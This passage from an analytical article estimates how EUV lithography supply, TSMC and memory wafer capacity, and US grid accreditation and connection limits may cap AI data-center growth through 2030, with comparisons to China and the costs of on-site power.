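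In October, ASML's chief executive said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would "not fully meet the demand of our customers" (dpa-AFX, *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook*, 2026) and that the company was looking for ways to go beyond 30% in 2028. Some customers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030. ASML hasn't published a target for 2030, but it plans to update its long-term outlook in June 2027.

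Growth of 30% would be slower than in 2026, when ASML expected to go from 44 machines to 65. ASML has made room for this growth by using its existing sites better. According to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company didn't need new clean rooms to meet demand.

Its suppliers are the harder part. An EUV machine has four main components, and each depends on specialists who can't quickly train replacements:

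- The light source, which ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego, fires a laser at droplets of tin three times each to produce the EUV light.
- The optics, mainly from the German company Carl Zeiss, use about 18 mirrors per machine. Each mirror has many extremely thin layers, and a small defect in any of them ruins it.
- Two moving stages hold the wafer and the patterned mask. They accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the force of gravity, yet have to line up to within a nanometer.

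Patel estimates that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss work on these optics, and that the whole supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands. Workers then take it apart, fly it to the customer and put it back together, a process that takes many months.

### The ceiling under other assumptions

ASML's higher output has a limited effect on the 2030 ceiling, because most of the machines that will be working then are already installed or due by 2028. If ASML makes 85 machines in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028, about 755 machines will exist at the end of 2030 instead of 700. If production keeps growing by 30% a year, the total will be about 860.

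On the other hand, Patel counts the machines delivered in 2030 as if they worked all year. If deliveries are spread evenly over the year, those machines work for an average of six months at most. The two corrections happen to cancel out:

| Assumption | All machines make AI chips | Half | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's calculation | 200 GW | 100 GW | 60 GW |
| Machines delivered in 2030 work half the year | 186 GW | 93 GW | 56 GW |
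| ASML makes 110 machines a year from 2028 | 216 GW | 108 GW | 65 GW |
| Both of the above | 200 GW | 100 GW | 60 GW |
| Patel's calculation, machines 13% faster | 226 GW | 113 GW | 68 GW |
| Patel's calculation, machines 50% faster | 300 GW | 150 GW | 90 GW |

The 13% is the gain from ASML's current model to the next. Applying it to every machine assumes that older machines improve as much, which is possible because ASML sells upgrades for machines already in factories. Patel left out all such gains for simplicity, although he expects the power of the light source to rise from 500 to 1,000 watts.

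Delays in installing the machines would lower Patel's ceiling. If reassembly takes six months, the machines delivered in 2030 add almost nothing to that year's output, and the ceiling falls to just over 170 GW. Finished wafers must then be packaged and installed in servers, so data centers opening early in 2030 will use chips from 2029.

AI's share of the machines matters more than any of these factors except a large gain in speed. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the 30 GW that Patel expects the world to add in 2026 would use about 105 machines, roughly a third of the average number at work that year. A 30% share in 2030 would mean that AI's share had not grown at the expense of phones and computers in four years. If demand stays strong, a share of 50 to 60% looks more likely, which gives 100 to 120 GW. SemiAnalysis's forecast for the United States implies about 120 GW worldwide in 2030, at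 the top of that range. BloombergNEF's chip scenario, at about 37 GW a year, would need less than a fifth of the machines.

### TSMC's factories

EUV machines don't limit production yet because chipmakers first need clean rooms to put them in. Patel expects clean rooms to be the tightest limit through 2027 and EUV machines to become the tightest in 2028 or 2029. Forecasts for the next few years are therefore better tested against the number of wafers that factories can process.

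| Year | Patel's forecast | 3 nm wafers a month | Memory wafers a month | Share of EUV capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 137,500 | 425,000 | 34% |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 229,000 | 708,000 | 46% |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 321,000 | 992,000 | 51% |
| 2029 | 90–100 GW | 413,000–458,000 | 1.3–1.4 million | 53–59% |

The wafer counts assume that every AI chip needs as many wafers per gigawatt as Rubin. The last column uses ASML's plans and Patel's figure for machine speed.

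The forecast for 2026 is consistent with the estimated wafer supply. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026, or about 100,000 a month. That would be enough for 21 to 23 GW at Rubin's ratio of wafers to gigawatts. The rest of the forecast capacity can come from Blackwell, which uses an older process and still outsells Rubin in 2026.

They expect AI's share of 3 nm wafers to reach 86% in 2027. Without new capacity, that share would support 30 to 33 GW. Reaching 50 GW on 3 nm wafers alone would take total output of about 266,000 wafers a month, over 50% more than TSMC could process in mid-2026. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026), TSMC plans to start mass production on new 3 nm lines in southern Taiwan in the first half of 2027 and at its second Arizona factory in the second half. These lines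 will contribute only part of a year's production because they take time to reach full output. TSMC is also converting some 5 nm lines to 3 nm, which adds Rubin chips partly at the expense of Blackwell. So 50 GW is possible, but only if the new lines start quickly and older chip designs supply several gigawatts.

The forecast of 70 GW for 2028 looks harder to reach. That would require 321,000 wafers a month for AI alone, nearly twice TSMC's whole 3 nm capacity in mid-2026. TSMC's newest process, 2 nm, will add a planned 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). Adding that to the 3 nm capacity of mid-2026 gives 260,000 to 275,000 wafers a month, which is still too few even if all of them were used for AI. Phones will use much of the 2 nm capacity at first, but their move to 2 nm will free 3 nm wafers for AI.

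The expansion under way could close the gap, and TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, should start making 3 nm chips in 2028. But TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, says that a factory needs one to two years after it is built to reach mass production, for a total of three to five years. Nearly all the wafers for 2028 must therefore come from factories already under construction in 2026. Chiam and colleagues blame TSMC's slow response to the AI boom, which began in late 2022. The company's capital spending didn't exceed its previous peak until 2025.

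Taking wafers from phones would help only a little. Smartphones use about 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026. Moving a quarter of those to AI would add about 2 GW, and moving all of them would add about 8 GW. TSMC is already running its 3 nm lines beyond their nominal capacity and shifting some steps to other factories.

Customers could also turn to Samsung and Intel, which are trying to win orders from companies that can't get enough wafers from TSMC. Elon Musk has proposed a much larger alternative, a "TeraFab" that would process a million wafers a month. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two but couldn't quickly develop a process for making advanced chips. When asked about the project, Wei similarly said there was no shortcut.

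### Memory and packaging

At Rubin's ratio, 70 GW would need almost a million memory wafers a month. According to Patel, no company yet makes that many wafers on a single process, though memory makers may reach that volume.

AI's share of the memory industry gives another way to judge the forecast. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free about 7% of all DRAM, the memory computers use while running programs. That would equal nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM, which is made of stacked DRAM, so HBM must account for about 9% of all DRAM, measured in bits. HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, so it uses 22 to 28% of DRAM wafers. If HBM demand grew at the same rate as capacity in Patel's forecast, which rises from 30 GW in 2026 to 70 GW in 2028, it would take the equivalent of half to two-thirds of the DRAM wafers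 made in 2026.

The requirement is probably higher. Rubin has 50% more HBM than the first Blackwell chips, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will have about four times as much as Rubin. Each main processor in a Rubin rack also has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as before. Some of this growth doesn't raise memory demand per gigawatt, because newer chips also draw more power. But Chiam and colleagues expect HBM growth to come more from memory per device than from the number of devices.

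Memory makers were slow to expand because they had been losing money as recently as 2023. Patel says it took about a year for AI demand to raise memory prices, and another three to six months for companies to start building. He expects new factories to add little output until late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought a factory in Taiwan that made older types of chips, and the other large producers are increasing output at their existing sites. ASML, which sells chipmaking equipment, expects its sales to memory makers to grow by more than 75% in 2026 and its sales to makers of advanced processors to grow by more than 25%, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

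Until new factories open, AI companies have to outbid other buyers. Patel expects smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027, mostly because higher memory prices make cheap phones unprofitable. Chiam and colleagues expect shipments of consumer devices to fall by only 10 to 15%. A 10% fall would free only about 3% of all DRAM, and they think memory makers have already planned for it. Even that memory may not go to AI chips, because ordinary DRAM has become about as profitable as HBM.

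In March, Patel argued against replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM in AI chips. His interviewer had suggested the switch because a wafer yields three to four times as many bits of ordinary DRAM as of HBM, and users might accept slower models for long tasks. Patel replied that the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. An HBM stack along the edge of a chip delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM in the same space delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, between one-fortieth and one-twentieth as much. He also said that customers pay most for fast answers, so there was little demand for a slower, cheaper service.

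Packaging, which Epoch AI considered one of the scarcest stages in its 2024 study, has become less of a problem. Chiam and colleagues describe TSMC's CoWoS capacity as tight but easing. TSMC has no reason to build more CoWoS capacity than its supply of 3 nm wafers can use, and other companies can do some of the packaging. Nvidia has already sent some to Amkor, and Amazon and Google are starting to use Intel's alternative to CoWoS. Packaging equipment is also simpler than lithography equipment, so suppliers can expand faster.

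### Could AI revenue buy faster expansion?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Patel's interviewer challenged the idea that ASML and its suppliers would stay so small. He estimated that a chip factory costing about $6 billion, including tools and clean rooms, could supply 1 GW of AI chips every year. If a gigawatt earned $100 billion a year, the chips made over five years would earn more than $1 trillion in that time. He argued that AI companies would find a way to pay for more mirrors because they could earn so much from the chips.

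The first year's chips run for five years, the second year's for four and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years. At $100 billion per gigawatt-year, they would earn $1.5 trillion. That assumed rate is high, since Patel put Anthropic's best result so far at about $50 billion per gigawatt. But even at $50 billion, with half going to everyone else in the supply chain, the return would be about 60 times the spending on the factory.

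Patel agreed that the money would eventually bring more supply, but said that higher demand takes a long time to reach the most distant suppliers. Each company builds somewhat less than its customers ask for, because it doubts that their demand will last. He said that in March, Zeiss saw no need to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year. By August it had accepted that target, though Patel thought the economics justified a higher one. He said a direct payment of $10 billion would change Zeiss's plans, but every other supplier would need a similar deal. He didn't expect such deals from 2026 through 2028, because the world was short of capital. He expected AI labs to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, while the industry's capital spending would reach about $2 trillion.

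Coordination is a stronger part of this reply than the shortage of capital. Companies that spend $2 trillion on data centers could find $10 billion, which is half a percent of that. But an AI lab that paid for extra mirrors would have no guarantee of getting the chips, and a supplier that expanded too far would bear the loss in a downturn. Long contracts can solve both problems. ASML's chief executive says that chipmakers are getting more long-term commitments from their own customers, which is one reason they are ordering machines so far ahead.

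The limit on chip production is also starting to affect prices. In March, Patel suggested that an investor could offer ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines two years later, then sell that right at a profit. He doubted that ASML would agree, and noted that it had never raised prices faster than it improved its machines. Since then, ASML has finished talks with its main customers about pricing machines according to their value. It expects the first effect on its results in 2027 and the full effect from 2028.

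The interviewer has so far been right about the direction. Within seven months of the March interview, ASML was considering an output for 2028 that Patel hadn't expected until 2030, and it was looking for ways to produce more. But Patel's point about timing still holds for this decade, because most of the benefit of higher output would come after 2030. If ASML doubled its output to 220 machines a year in 2029 and 2030, the ceiling for 2030 would rise from 200 GW to about 247 GW, allowing for part-year operation.

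### Using older factories

In the March interview, Patel's interviewer also proposed making AI chips in factories that don't need EUV. TSMC has a lot of 7 nm capacity, which he guessed was similar to its 3 nm capacity. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the newer B100 a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain came from better design, which engineers could apply to a new 7 nm chip. If using the older process only halved performance, he reasoned, those factories might supply enough chips for another 50 or 100 GW.

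Patel thought this could happen if computing became valuable enough, but he expected a much larger loss of performance. Large models run on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 160 GPUs for a single copy of one model. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. A 7 nm chip holds fewer circuits, so the same model has to be split across more chips and loses more time moving data. He said Blackwell can be about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper generation at running some models, even though its raw computing speed is only two or three times as high.

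That comparison partly supports the interviewer. As Patel pointed out, Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing, so the 20-fold gain came from design and networking. Patel replied that engineers could transfer some, but not all, of those improvements to 7 nm chips. They could also put more dies in one package, as Huawei has done, though the same method works for 3 nm chips.

Memory is also an obstacle, because chips from older factories still need HBM. Making memory takes around 40% of the EUV passes in Patel's calculation. Moving the processors to 7 nm would free the other 60% but would not ease the memory shortage. The older chips would also use more electricity for the same work, so total capacity in gigawatts could grow much faster than computing capacity.

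Export controls prevent Chinese manufacturers from buying EUV machines, so they are already trying a version of this plan, making 7 nm chips with DUV machines from ASML. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines of its own by 2030, but not to make them in large numbers. In August he estimated that Chinese factories would produce enough chips for 5 to 10 GW in 2028. He thought China might add 50 GW in 2029, but if most of that used domestic chips, it would provide only as much computing as 20 GW of American chips. The EUV ceiling doesn't include chips made with DUV machines, so the world could add more gigawatts than the ceiling.

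## The limit from the US grid

If the United States gets 70% of the AI capacity in Patel's chip-based forecast, it will add 21 GW in 2026 and 35 GW in 2027. The US grid probably won't gain enough generation to supply that. SemiAnalysis estimates that new power plants add about 15 GW a year that grid planners can count on, enough for roughly 12 GW of IT power even if no other customer uses more electricity. Data centers can grow faster than that for a while by using up the grid's spare capacity, generating their own power or agreeing to cut demand when supplies are short.

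### What the country is building

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), a federal statistics agency, collects developers' plans for large power plants. According to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, the most since 2002. Solar accounted for 27.2 GW, batteries for 15 GW, and wind, gas and other sources for the remaining 11 GW or so. Developers planned to add a record 86 GW in 2026, including 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas.

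Some of these plants will open late. In mid-2025, developers still planned to add 64 GW that year (EIA, 2025), and they completed 83% of it. At the same rate, they would complete about 71 GW in 2026. Batteries have kept closer to schedule. EIA (2026) counted 8.3 GW of new batteries in the first half of 2026 and another 14 GW planned for the second half, a total just below the original plan.

In 2002, the previous record year, developers added 58 GW, of which 57 GW ran on natural gas and could operate at any hour. Electrek's *Renewables' installed capacity to beat natural gas within a year* (2026) reports that renewables and batteries should add about 82.9 GW in the year to June 2027, while fossil-fuel and nuclear capacity falls by about 3.1 GW. Owners may postpone some of the retirements, but nearly all the growth will still come from plants that depend on the weather or on stored energy.

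### How planners credit each plant

Planners usually measure accredited capacity as *effective load carrying capability*, or ELCC. A plant's ELCC is the amount of constant new demand the grid could serve once the plant is running, without becoming less reliable.

Suppose a grid has 100 GW of dependable plants. Demand peaks at 100 GW at 5 p.m. and is still 95 GW at 8 p.m., after sunset. The grid has no room for a data center that runs around the clock. A developer then builds 10 GW of solar panels, which produce 6 GW at 5 p.m. and nothing at 8 p.m. Supply rises to 106 GW at 5 p.m. but stays at 100 GW at 8 p.m., so the grid can take 5 GW of constant new demand before it runs short at 8 p.m. The panels have an ELCC of 5 GW, or 50% of their nameplate capacity. Another 10 GW of panels would have an ELCC of zero, because they would add no supply at 8 p.m., when the grid now reaches its limit.

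A real calculation simulates thousands of hours of weather, demand and equipment failures to estimate the chance of a shortage. The result is similar. Each additional solar farm does less to prevent shortages than the one before, because solar farms all produce power at about the same time.

The capacity credit for batteries also falls as a grid adds more of them. A 1 GW battery that holds four hours of energy can supply 1 GW through a four-hour shortage, but it averages only 0.5 GW through an eight-hour one. The first batteries on a grid receive a high credit because they cover short evening peaks. Once those peaks are covered, the remaining risk comes from longer shortages, which four-hour batteries can't cover alone. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that another four-hour battery now adds little accredited capacity on most US grids. The credit for eight-hour batteries would start high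 and then fall in the same way.

The same plant can get very different credits in different regions. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, covers 13 states from the mid-Atlantic to Illinois and bases each plant type's credit on the value of adding one more plant of that type. MISO, which runs much of the central US grid, sets different credits for each season. In some congested parts of Texas, planners assume that new solar farms contribute nothing when supply is tightest.

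### From 86 GW to 15 GW

Ontiveros and colleagues tracked 40,000 generating units, forecast when each new one would open and applied their own ELCC credits. In June 2026 they expected "barely 15GW" of net new accredited capacity a year, rising above 20 GW by the end of the decade. They forecast more than 20 GW each of new solar and batteries a year, but less than 10 GW of new gas in both 2026 and 2027.

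Analysts found too few gas plants far enough along in construction to open before 2028. Gas turbines and the transformers that connect generators to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. These delays have roughly doubled the time needed to develop a gas plant, so even a very large order placed in 2026 would add little capacity before 2030.

SemiAnalysis calculates its credits with a proprietary model, but EIA's list of planned plants allows a rough check. The credits below are round numbers chosen for illustration:

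| Type of plant | Planned for 2026 | Assumed credit | Accredited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 10% | 4.3 GW |
| Batteries | 24 GW | 20–50% | 4.8–12 GW |
| Wind | 11.8 GW | 30% | 3.5 GW |
| Gas | 6.3 GW | 80% | 5.0 GW |
| Total | 85.5 GW | 21–29% | 18–25 GW |

If developers complete 83% of their plans, as they did in 2025, the total falls to between 15 and 21 GW, and retirements reduce it further. SemiAnalysis's 15 GW therefore looks reasonable if new batteries are given a low credit and somewhat pessimistic if the credit is 50%. Much of the uncertainty about firm new supply comes from not knowing how long future shortages will last.

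The ceiling is about 12 GW of IT power, which is 15 GW divided by 1.25 to allow for cooling and losses. This is close to BloombergNEF's record of 10 GW for grid connections in a year. By 2030, 20 GW of new accredited capacity would cover at most a quarter of the 84 GW of data centers that SemiAnalysis expects that year.

Other customers need some of the new supply too. EIA expects US electricity use to rise from 4,195 TWh in 2025 to 4,268 TWh in 2026 and 4,391 TWh in 2027, according to the World Economic Forum. Those increases would raise average demand by 8 GW in 2026 and another 14 GW in 2027. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) cites forecasts that data centers will account for up to 44% of the growth in US electricity use through 2028. If data centers received 44% of the new accredited capacity, they could add about 5 GW of IT power a year.

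### PJM's missing reserve

The United States has been adding data centers faster than this partly by using up grid headroom, the accredited capacity left after a grid covers its peak demand and required reserve. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that national headroom was close to zero in mid-2026 and will be negative by 2027. They also cite a 2025 assessment by NERC, the body that oversees North American grid reliability, which found a risk of shortfalls in 13 of 23 areas over the next decade.

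PJM publishes enough detail to follow the calculation. It holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. In December 2025 it held the auction for June 2027 through May 2028. The figures below come from Langbein (2025), in *27/28 BRA Results*, and from PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025):

- Forecast peak demand: 164.6 GW
- Peak demand plus a 20% reserve: 197.5 GW of installed capacity
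- Accredited capacity required: 197.5 GW × 77.2% average credit ≈ 152.4 GW
- Accredited capacity committed: 134.5 GW in the auction + 11.3 GW from utilities that arrange their own supply = 145.8 GW
- Shortfall: 152.4 − 145.8 = 6.6 GW

PJM later lowered the shortfall to 6.5 GW to account for customers who cut their demand when prices rise. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) puts the reserve margin at 14.4%, below the 20% target.

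PJM applies the 20% reserve to installed capacity, before it discounts plants for accreditation, so it needs only 0.926 GW of accredited capacity for each gigawatt of peak demand. This can be less than the summer peak because PJM accredits plants based on how they perform when shortages are most likely, and that risk is shifting to winter, when demand is lower. A gigawatt of IT power in PJM therefore needs about 1.16 GW of accredited capacity (1.25 × 0.926), compared with 1.5 GW if 20% is simply added to facility power. Depending on the method, 15 GW of new accredited capacity would serve between 10 and 13 GW of IT power. At PJM's ratio, the 6.5 GW shortfall is equivalent to about 5.6 GW of IT power.

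PJM could miss its reserve target without having blackouts. The 20% reserve is meant to limit shortages to about one event in ten years, and a smaller reserve makes shortages more likely. Regulators could accept that risk and keep connecting data centers, so headroom is a softer limit than the number of EUV machines. But each new data center that needs power at the peak increases the risk.

Higher prices wouldn't have closed the gap in time. The auction cleared at its price cap, $333.44 per megawatt per day, and PJM turned down only about 0.8 GW of offers for exceeding it. Most new plants that could open by June 2027 had applied for a grid connection between 2015 and 2021, before the surge in demand. About 54 GW of older plants in PJM had also retired between 2011 and 2023. New gas plants and flat demand made those retirements manageable at the time, but the retirements removed the surplus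 that data centers could have used.

PJM attributes much of the remaining delay to problems outside its approval process. About 57 GW of projects have finished its studies and have signed or been offered connection agreements. Since 2020, developers have canceled about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas. Ontiveros and colleagues blame permit denials, late equipment and failed financing. PJM has an interest in this explanation because critics blame its slow studies. The long gap between applications and openings partly supports those critics.

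The next auction produced almost the same result. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives a shortfall of 6.8 GW and a reserve margin of 14.4% for the year starting in June 2028. The capacity committed in the auction rose by 3.7 GW, mainly because owners offered more of their existing capacity and PJM raised the capacity credits it gives plants. New plants and upgrades accounted for only 0.5 GW, enough for less than 0.5 GW of IT power.

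Under PJM's rules, a third large shortfall in a row would lead to a special auction for more capacity. Rather than wait for that, PJM planned after the July result to ask the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power markets, for permission to buy extra capacity in September 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. Guaranteed payments may help developers finance new plants, but developers will still have to wait for turbines.

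### Transmission and connection delays

Even a grid with plenty of accredited capacity may lack the power lines and substations to deliver it to a particular site. PJM reports that delayed transmission upgrades have significantly changed how much capacity it can count on importing into parts of the mid-Atlantic and into Dominion's territory, which includes Northern Virginia. New generation elsewhere does little for a data center behind a transmission bottleneck.

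The country could fall short of 12 GW of new grid-connected IT power even if it adds the full 15 GW of accredited capacity, because new plants in one region can't always serve data centers in another. Texas accounts for 40% of the solar capacity and 53% of the battery capacity planned for 2026, but its grid has only small links to the rest of the country. The accredited capacity those plants add can serve data centers in Texas, but not in Virginia.

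Norris and colleagues report that some utilities quote waits of 7 to 10 years for large connections. The slowest and most expensive work is usually expanding the transmission system to handle the hours of the year when the grid is most strained. A utility that assumes a data center will draw full power in those hours may require new lines, transformers and circuit breakers before connecting it.

Utilities also postpone connection dates. Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility agrees to supply 500 MW in 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because its equipment won't arrive in time. Developers often have to post large financial guarantees, while the utility may pay no penalty for the delay. SemiAnalysis doesn't expect a major expansion of transmission until the 2030s.

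Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, a business professor at University College Dublin, sees the shortage as mainly local. He told Live Science, for its article *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, that large AI campuses grow faster than grid upgrades and government approvals. Developers can move to places with spare capacity, and SemiAnalysis says the best developers find "hidden" capacity that utilities have missed. The national transmission shortage is therefore less severe than the longest waits suggest, though the best sites will fill up first.

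### Can power stop the build-out?

Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as the tightest constraint on US computing capacity. Epoch AI's December 2025 article *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* takes the opposite view.

The cost of electricity supports Epoch AI's position. At PJM's capped price, the accredited capacity for a gigawatt of IT power costs about $140 million a year. If the data center runs at 70% of capacity and pays $100 per megawatt-hour, a fairly high price, its electricity costs another $770 million a year. The computing equipment costs $40 to 50 billion by Patel's estimate, or $8 to 10 billion a year if it lasts five years. Power therefore costs about a tenth as much as the equipment, and an AI company could pay twice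 the normal price without changing its plans much.

The United States has also built firm capacity much faster in the past. At an 80% credit, the 57 GW of gas plants added in 2002 would be worth about 46 GW of accredited capacity, enough for 36 GW of IT power, or three times what SemiAnalysis's current figure allows. The country could probably build at this scale again if customers paid enough, but turbine makers would have to expand first. With lead times of three to four years, most of the new capacity would come at the end of the decade or later.

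The forecasters therefore disagree partly because they consider different years and count different sources of power. SemiAnalysis is very pessimistic about the grid but confident in on-site power, so its overall conclusion is closer to Epoch AI's than to CSIS's. A forecaster who counted only firm grid power would expect far slower growth through 2028.

### Data centers that cut demand at the peak

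Data-center capacity could grow faster, without waiting for new power plants, if data centers were flexible about when they use power. Grids are built for a few hours of extreme demand and have spare capacity the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues, at Duke University, estimated how much constant new demand the existing US system could accept if the new customers reduced their use during those hours. The 76 GW figure that Epoch AI cites comes from their study.

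The researchers studied 22 grid regions that serve 95% of the country's peak demand. They started with each region's past hourly demand and set a limit at the seasonal peak that planners were already prepared to serve. They then added the same amount of new demand to every hour and cut it back whenever the total exceeded the limit. They kept raising the new demand until the cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity it would use in a year at full power.

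| Electricity cut per year | New demand the grid could accept | Equivalent IT power | Average length of each cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 61 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 78 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 101 GW | 2.5 hours |

A 0.25% cut equals switching off completely for 22 hours a year. Most cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over more hours. In nearly 90% of those hours, the new customers could keep at least half their demand.

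These totals are one-time gains, so they aren't directly comparable with SemiAnalysis's 15 GW a year. If annual US additions reach the 25 to 36 GW that Rystad Energy forecasts, 76 GW would last two to three years. Data centers connected since the study and other growth in demand have already used some of it.

PJM has the most flexible headroom in the study, about 18 GW at a 0.5% cut, even though its auctions show a shortage. Both results can be right because PJM is short of capacity in a small number of high-risk hours, and a data center that switches off in those hours doesn't add to the shortage. Flexible data centers would let PJM serve more customers, but they wouldn't fill the existing gap.

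The study probably overstates how much demand the grid could connect. It leaves out transmission limits and the time power plants need to start up or change output. It also assumes cuts only when demand is very high, but many shortages happen because plants fail. A winter storm that disables gas plants for two days would require much longer cuts than the two-hour average. Norris and colleagues say the country will still need new power plants and transmission.

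### What flexibility would require

Occasional cuts in power cost an AI company far less than a delay in opening a data center. Patel gives Anthropic's best annual result as $50 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, losing 0.25% of a year's computing would cost about $125 million per gigawatt, while opening a year late would cost $50 billion.

Some operators already accept more downtime than this. Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's own AI data centers have no backup generators and are meant to run only 99% of the time, which allows for 88 hours of downtime a year, including equipment failures. An operator without generators would have to slow or stop its computers during a cut, move work to another region or install batteries. A battery that could supply half of a site's demand for two hours would cover an average cut, but not a long winter shortage.

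eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that the US energy secretary's advisory board thinks operators could send some user requests to data centers on less stressed grids, but still sees a need for new firm power. A large training run is harder to move, though its operator could pause it if the software saves progress often enough. A data center's landlord may also have promised its tenant constant power, in which case the two would have to agree on who bears the cost of a cut.

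Grid operators need to know that data centers will cut their demand as agreed. PJM says that more than 90% of data-center demand is continuous, and it wants better evidence that AI data centers can be flexible. If a utility connects 1 GW of demand on the understanding that it will drop to 500 MW at the peak, the utility needs a contract, meters and the ability to enforce the cut. PJM also wants flexible demand to respond automatically through its power market, so that operators don't have to call for cuts manually in an emergency.

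Regulators would have to let utilities rely on these promises when deciding which upgrades a new customer needs. If the utility still plans for the data center's full demand at the peak, flexibility won't speed up the connection. SemiAnalysis agrees that flexibility could free tens of gigawatts but expects commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow its adoption. Adding a large share of Duke's 76 GW by 2028 therefore seems unlikely, though even a few gigawatts a year would be noticeable compared with 12 GW.

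### New connection rules and the pause in Texas

FERC has begun to change the rules for large customers. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers located at power plants. At the Energy Department's direction, it also opened a rulemaking on faster connections for customers larger than 20 MW. In June 2026 it approved a faster process for connecting new power plants in PJM, with studies that take about ten months.

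The faster studies will help most with projects that developers can build quickly, such as batteries and upgrades to existing plants, and much less with a new gas plant that takes four years to build. The rules for large customers could matter more if they require utilities to offer flexible connections, because a data center can use those without waiting for new generation.

Texas has gone further than PJM in this direction. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, approved a connection process called Batch Zero in June 2026, and the rules took effect on July 11. ERCOT now studies large requests in groups and limits how much power each site may draw from the grid. A flexible data center can connect at its full size if it lets ERCOT reduce its demand when transmission is short. For example, a 150 MW site might have to drop to 100 MW at times until new lines are ready. A site that builds its own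 generation can also connect more computing equipment than the grid alone could support.

This is close to the approach in the Duke study, and it addresses the transmission limits that the study's estimate left out. The study estimated Texas's flexible headroom at 10 GW with a 0.5% cut. Most of that would have to come from data centers that don't yet have grid approval, so a long pause on approvals could leave much of it unused.

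The pause on grid approvals was still in effect in late November 2026, and the governor-elect had promised to follow it with a moratorium in January. Projects that already have approval can go ahead. For the others, political permission may now matter more than accredited capacity, even though Texas is adding more solar and battery capacity than any other state.

### China's annual additions

Caroline Wang, an analyst at Climate Energy Finance, estimates that China connected 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. That is eight times what US developers added in 2025. Wind and solar made up 83% of the Chinese total, so the difference in accredited capacity is probably smaller. But China also added 54 GW of coal and gas plants. At an 80% credit, those plants alone would count for about 43 GW, nearly three times SemiAnalysis's figure for all US additions.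 At an average credit of 15%, wind and solar would add about 53 GW more.

Factories, homes and vehicles use much of this new supply, so it isn't all available for data centers. China is also much shorter of chips than of power. Patel expects 5 to 10 GW of domestic AI chips in 2028, which would need only a small fraction of the firm capacity the country adds in a year.

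## On-site power, electrical equipment and the cost of speed

An AI company that can't get enough power from the US grid can build a power plant at its data center. This usually costs more than grid power, but generation is such a small part of a data center's cost that the company could pay double for it to open sooner. This argument is strong for a single buyer with plenty of money but weaker for the industry as a whole, which has to wait for factories to expand. Paying more also doesn't speed up every permit or pipeline.

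### What doubling the price would cost

*Thoughts on the AI buildout*, by Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, argues that AI companies could get gas turbines sooner by paying more for them. The three largest makers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, expected to sell about 100 GW of turbines for $100 billion over five years. Together they invest about $5 billion a year across all their divisions. If AI companies paid $200 billion for the same turbines, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment, which should give the makers ample reason to speed up. The essay estimates that power generation makes up about 7% of a data center's cost and chips 60 to 70%, so doubling the cost of generation would make the whole data center about 7% more expensive.

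Newer figures support the 7%. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, estimate that an off-grid power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The building and the plant together commonly cost more than $20 billion. With Dylan Patel's price for computing equipment, one gigawatt costs roughly:

- Computing equipment: $40–50 billion
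- Building, cooling and electrical equipment: $15 billion
- On-site power plant: $5 billion
- Total: $60–70 billion, of which the power plant is 7–8%

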